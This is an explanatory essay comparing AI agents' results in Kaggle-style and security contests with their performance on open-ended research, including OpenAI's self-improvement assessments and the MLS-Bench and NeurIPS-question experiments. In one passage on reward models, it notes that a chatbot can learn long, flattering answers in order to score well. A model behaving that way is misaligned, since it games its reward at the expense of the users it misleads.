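Security contests give some idea of how common mixed teams of humans and agents can be. Hack The Box gave agents designated accounts in its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, so the teams that used them can be counted. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. Agents were therefore more common among the strongest teams, whose members may have been ahead anyway. The designated accounts earned only 4.6 per cent of all points, so a team with an agent didn't necessarily have it do most of the work.

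Kaggle's medal winners may include a similar share of agent users, but the security figures can't establish this. Jean-François Puget, a leading Kaggle competitor, wrote about the Akkadian contest that the era of manual competing on the site was over. According to darragh, Puget didn't think fully automated competing had begun.

An organiser can keep a human baseline by ranking teams with and without agents separately on the same problems, as Hack The Box did in November 2025. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 per cent. The only team to solve all 36 challenges was human-only, and the best team with AI solved 32. A Kaggle contest could use the same design, but entrants work at home for weeks, so it would depend on those in the human division not using agents.

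## Competition skill and the work of frontier AI laboratories

A gold medal in a live Kaggle contest would show that an agent can build an excellent predictor for a problem someone else has set up. AI laboratories do some work of this kind, but they also have to decide which problems to work on and what would count as solving them. Chan and colleagues write that they chose MLE-bench's contests to reflect "day-to-day skills that ML engineers use in frontier labs". Engineering is only one part of a research project, though, and they concede that real research may lack a contest's clear question, clean data and fixed metric.

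### Which parts of a research project a contest contains

A project at a laboratory might begin with a suspicion that some of a model's training data is harming its reasoning, and end months later with a decision about how to train the next model. Researchers go back and forth between the stages, but most projects include all of these:

| Stage | In an MLE-bench contest | What the agent still has to do |
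|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | supplied | nothing |
| Gathering data | supplied | clean the data and put it in a usable form |
| Defining a metric | supplied | set up its own validation data |
| Designing experiments | contained | choose which models and changes to try |
| Large distributed training | omitted | make the training fit on one GPU |
| Debugging | contained | fix code that it mostly wrote itself |
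| Interpreting results | partly contained | judge whether a score really improved |
| Deciding what to do next | partly contained | choose the next change, but never drop the question |

In a competition, the organisers complete some stages of the work in advance and take the risk that a mistake there will waste all the work that follows. The OpenVaccine organisers, for example, had already decided that RNA decay was worth predicting, so competitors could be confident that reducing the error was useful.

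Competing also requires less interpretation than research does. If averaging five models raises the validation score, a competitor can submit the average without explaining the improvement. A researcher usually needs to know why a change helped, because the reason determines whether it will help in a larger model or on different data.

### A chatbot contest beside a language-model training run

One of MLE-bench's medium-complexity contests is unusually close to the work of AI laboratories. Competitors see a user's prompt and two chatbots' answers, and predict which answer the user preferred. Laboratories train similar predictors, called reward models, to teach chatbots to give answers that people like.

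The original contest had about 55,000 training examples. MLE-bench moves a tenth of them into its test set, which leaves the agent about 49,500. The agent can adapt a pretrained language model to these examples.

A laboratory that builds a reward model has to decide whose preferences to collect and whether it wants to encourage them. A chatbot trained to get high scores from that model may learn to give answers that people dislike, such as long and flattering ones. This can't happen in the contest, where the answers are fixed, so a predictor with the same weakness could still win gold.

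Training a language model from scratch is a different kind of problem, mainly because of its size. A common estimate of the arithmetic involved is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, include tasks in which an agent tries to improve the training of a language model with 345 million parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, one such run would take about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A frontier model is far larger. Suppose a laboratory trains one with 400 billion parameters, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

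The table converts these figures into hours on an H100, a GPU that laboratories have used widely, assuming $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The A10 in MLE-bench's standard set-up has about an eighth of the H100's peak speed.

| | Chatbot contest | Small language model | Frontier-scale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 49,500 pairs of answers | 7 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
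| Hardware and time | one A10 for 24 hours | one H100 for 10 hours | 16,000 H100s for 65 days |
| H100-hours | 3 | 10 | 25 million |

The frontier run uses roughly eight million times as much computing power as the agent gets for the contest, a gap so wide that errors in these estimates hardly matter. Engineers have to split the model across thousands of chips, keep the chips supplied with data and recover when some of them fail. Because they can't try 50 versions and submit the best one, they have to run small experiments first and judge which results will still hold in the full model.

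### Which skills carry over

Competition skill is most clearly relevant to the everyday work of AI laboratories. Chan and colleagues point to preparing large datasets that mix images, text and other formats, managing training scripts that run for hours, and finding out why a model performs badly, all of which laboratory engineers do. An agent in a competition must also divide a limited budget between trying new ideas and training its best one for longer, as a research team does with its share of a computing cluster.

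Some laboratory work is essentially a competition. When the goal is to train a small model to a given quality in less time, an agent can try hundreds of changes and measure the results automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such projects in which agents reportedly beat human experts. One project sped up the training of a model roughly the size of GPT-2, and another used weaker models to train stronger ones.

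Skill at winning medals may not carry over to the work of a frontier laboratory. Kaggle competitors often combine many models, as Chris Deotte did with 150, but a laboratory can't easily serve that many to millions of users for a slightly better answer. In crowded contests, a medal can also depend on the third or fourth decimal place of the score, so an agent learns to tune settings that would make no noticeable difference elsewhere. Results from models small enough to train several times in a day don't show whether an improvement holds at a larger scale. The agents in DrivenData's trials avoided even the long training runs that they had time for.

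These objections apply more to high ranks than to basic competence. An agent that can't load a large dataset or finish a training run will fail on Kaggle and would be of little use in a laboratory. Once most agents can do both, the difference between a bronze and a gold medal is much weaker evidence of how useful they would be in a laboratory.

### How OpenAI uses MLE-bench in safety assessments

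OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is capable enough in a dangerous area to need stronger safeguards. One of these areas is AI self-improvement, in which OpenAI rates a model High if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI publishes its assessments in each model's system card.

MLE-bench has been one of several tests that inform this judgement. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists four, and OpenAI used the 30-contest version of MLE-bench alongside a test on its engineers' code changes, ten tasks from PaperBench (which asks agents to reproduce published AI papers) and a set of questions called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. By the card for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI had a partly different set:

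| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | reproduce real changes to a large internal codebase | GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of earlier models |
| MLE-bench, 30 contests | win at least bronze | GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Internal research debugging | find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | 50.5% for GPT-5.5, no significant gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
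| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | explain 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day | at most 5.8%, by GPT-5.3-Codex |

The debugging test and OpenAI-Proof Q&A are much closer to a laboratory's daily work. The bugs in the debugging test had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A had occupied a whole team for more than a day. They include unexplained drops in performance and strange readings during training, and a model has to work out what went wrong from the code and records of the time. A score of 5.8 per cent means solving about one problem in 20.

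GPT-5.5 did better than its predecessor in Kaggle contests but was not clearly better at debugging research, and it scored below the older GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. This suggests that a gain on MLE-bench doesn't bring an equal gain on laboratory problems. The evidence is thin, though. With 41 bugs, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, solving one more problem would nearly double the best score.

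OpenAI sets no MLE-bench medal rate for the High threshold and weighs the four results together. (The sentence in the GPT-5.5 card that rules out High capability names GPT-5.4 Thinking instead, probably because someone copied it from that model's card.) In July 2026, OpenAI again judged that none of its three new models reached High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

MLE-bench was more useful for this purpose when agents did badly on it. In 2024, an agent that won medals in 17 per cent of attempts failed at most problems even though people had supplied the question, data and metric. That was good evidence that it couldn't replace a research engineer, who has to work without such help. That evidence no longer applies to an agent that wins medals in 70 per cent of contests, but such an agent still hasn't shown that it can do the rest of the job. A low medal rate can therefore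 help to rule out a dangerous capability, while a high one is mainly a reason for OpenAI to rely on harder tests.

One advantage of MLE-bench over the internal tests is that outsiders can run it themselves. For the tests based on OpenAI's own bugs and delays, they have to trust the scores OpenAI reports. But MLE-bench's openness also increases the risk of contamination.

### Inventing a method that works elsewhere

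A Kaggle entry only has to work on one dataset, but a new training method is of little use to a laboratory unless it works on other datasets and in larger models. Lyu and colleagues designed MLS-Bench to test whether agents can invent methods that generalize this way. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas, including language models, robotics and forecasting. In each task, an agent may change a single component, such as the rule that updates a model's weights, while the rest of the program stays fixed. The grader rejects entries that exceed a size limit, so the agent can't raise its score by building a bigger model.

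Every task comes with at least three strong methods by human researchers, and the agent gets their full code. The grader tests the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. In each setting, the worst human method for a given measurement scores 0 and the best scores 50 out of 100. The task's score is the geometric mean over the settings:

$$S = \left(S_1 \times S_2 \times \cdots \times S_K\right)^{1/K}$$

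Using the geometric mean penalizes methods that work in only some of the settings. A method that scores 80, 80 and 10 has an ordinary average of 57 but a geometric mean of 40.

The main experiment allowed each agent 20 actions, up to three of which could be test runs. These are the average scores over the 12 areas:

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
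| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |

The human average is below 50 because the best method overall on a task isn't necessarily the best in every setting. An agent could have scored about 42.6 by resubmitting the best human method available to it. When asked for a new method, all five agents scored lower than that on average.

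Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human figure in robotics (45.6 against 41.7) and in optimisation and theory (50.1 against 41.3), but fell far behind in the area covering privacy and resistance to attacks (27.6 against 45.6). The limit of three test runs is also tight compared with the much longer projects that produced the human methods. All the leading models in the table now have newer successors, so the gap with humans may have narrowed since May 2026.

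Lyu and colleagues also tried instructing agents to tune an existing method as well as they could instead of inventing one, which is closer to what a Kaggle competitor does. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored higher with the new instructions, especially after several rounds. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about the same with both sets of instructions. So the weaker models are better at tuning than at inventing, but this gap may be shrinking as models improve.

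Human experts who read the submissions found that most of the methods presented as new recombined parts of methods the agents had been given. New components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why they should help. Human researchers also recombine old ideas, so doing so isn't a serious flaw in itself, but the agents' combinations mostly did not outperform the methods they drew on.

Another experiment most closely resembles planning a frontier training run. On five of the language-model tasks, agents normally had three full training runs of the 345-million-parameter model. Lyu and colleagues let them use the compute from the first two runs however they liked, on models as small as 51 million parameters and for as many tokens as they chose. That compute was enough for 13 runs of the smallest model on the full amount of data. A good researcher should benefit from this freedom, because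 small runs can eliminate bad ideas before a full run.

The agents mostly did worse with this budget. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and still scored lower than before. The agents seem to have been poor at choosing small experiments that would predict the result of a large one. Kaggle contests hardly test this skill, because an agent can usually train its final model several times. However, the test covered only five tasks, and the agents had no practice with this kind of budget.

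More searching didn't help much either. Lyu and colleagues ran an evolutionary search, broadly similar to those that win Kaggle medals, and gave it scores from two of a task's three settings. Its scores in those two held steady or rose, while its score in the hidden third setting fell. The same search would have done well in a Kaggle contest, where the hidden test data usually comes from the same source as the training data.

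### Two research questions without a metric

MLS-Bench still supplies the question and an automatic score, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions without an automatic score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent had to answer each question and write its own paper, which an author of the original paper then reviewed as a conference submission. Because the originals were unpublished, the agent couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online.

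One question was whether researchers can break down a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a warning system for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. The system had to raise an alarm when changes in new data made the predictions less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit and full web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

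The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The only technical fault that needed a human was a bug in OpenClaw.

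Both papers were nevertheless clear failures. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no warning system of the intended kind could work.

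Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. However, the agent proposed a simpler detector that beat two existing methods on artificially altered data. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on such data but only 0.60 on data that had changed naturally.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both spent less than half of their budget for model calls.

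The missing metric mattered here. In a contest, an agent can use a validation score to tell which of two programs is better, and a scaffold can return to an earlier version when the score falls. A reviewer's complaint that the data is unrepresentative doesn't come with a number or a list of possible changes. The agent has to decide whether the complaint is fatal and how to respond, and the search methods that work so well on Kaggle don't help with either decision.

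The result warrants caution for several reasons. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were publicly sceptical of imminent, runaway self-improvement in AI. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing to report, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. They also had six days, while the original authors had spent months. More time might not have helped much, though, since the agents left much of their budget unused.

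The OpenClaw scaffold might also have been at fault, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. This agent did better by finding a dataset with a natural change, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. The failures were similar enough that OpenClaw is unlikely to be the main cause.

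### What a few comparisons can show

Several models and agents now have results on both competitions and less specified research:

| System | Competition result | Research result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medals in 73.3% of MLE-bench contests | two papers, scored 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medals in 65.3% of attempts, in MLEvolve | 34.9 on MLS-Bench, against 42.6 for the best human methods |
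| AIRA2 | beat 81.5% of entries on MLE-bench-30 | beat the best published result on 6 of 20 AIRS-Bench tasks |

AIRS-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks with automatic scores. The AIRA2 results are for the version that Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran for 24 hours with Gemini 3.1. It beat the best published result on six out of 20 tasks. That is a lower figure than the 81.5 per cent, but the standard is harder, because beating the best published result is more like finishing first on Kaggle than like beating a typical entry. AIRA2's result is the best evidence here that an agent built for contests can also do useful research, as long as the research has a metric.

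The standards also differ in the other rows. A medal can mean a place in the top 40 per cent of a small contest, while NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, most of which come from specialists who have worked on them for months. So some of the gap between a 73 per cent medal rate and two rejected papers reflects the higher standard for papers. Some also reflects a different setup, since Opus 4.8 won its medals in the Claude Code scaffold with much more hardware than usual.

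Two papers are also too few to establish a success rate. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still have a one in four chance of failing twice. The reviews are more informative than the count, because reviewers rated both papers far below the standard for acceptance and found the same faults in each. The reviews are good evidence that these agents had a serious weakness in judgement, but weak evidence of how often it would make them fail on other questions.

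Rankings of models are no more conclusive. OpenAI compared three models on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in six. Even a close match across many models wouldn't show that getting better at Kaggle makes a model better at research, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

A more direct test would be to give the MLS-Bench tasks to a model before and after training it on archived contests. If the trained version won many more medals but invented no better methods, competition skill would be largely separate from the skill that MLS-Bench measures. If it improved on both, Chan and colleagues would have better support for their view that a model able to solve much of MLE-bench can probably do many open-ended machine-learning tasks.

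How much competition skill matters to a laboratory depends on how the laboratory makes progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development relies on open questions and how much on improving well-defined metrics. They note that OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to train a smaller model and saving its researchers several weeks. An agent could speed up a laboratory considerably this way while people still chose the questions, and competition skill would then matter more than the two rejected papers suggest.
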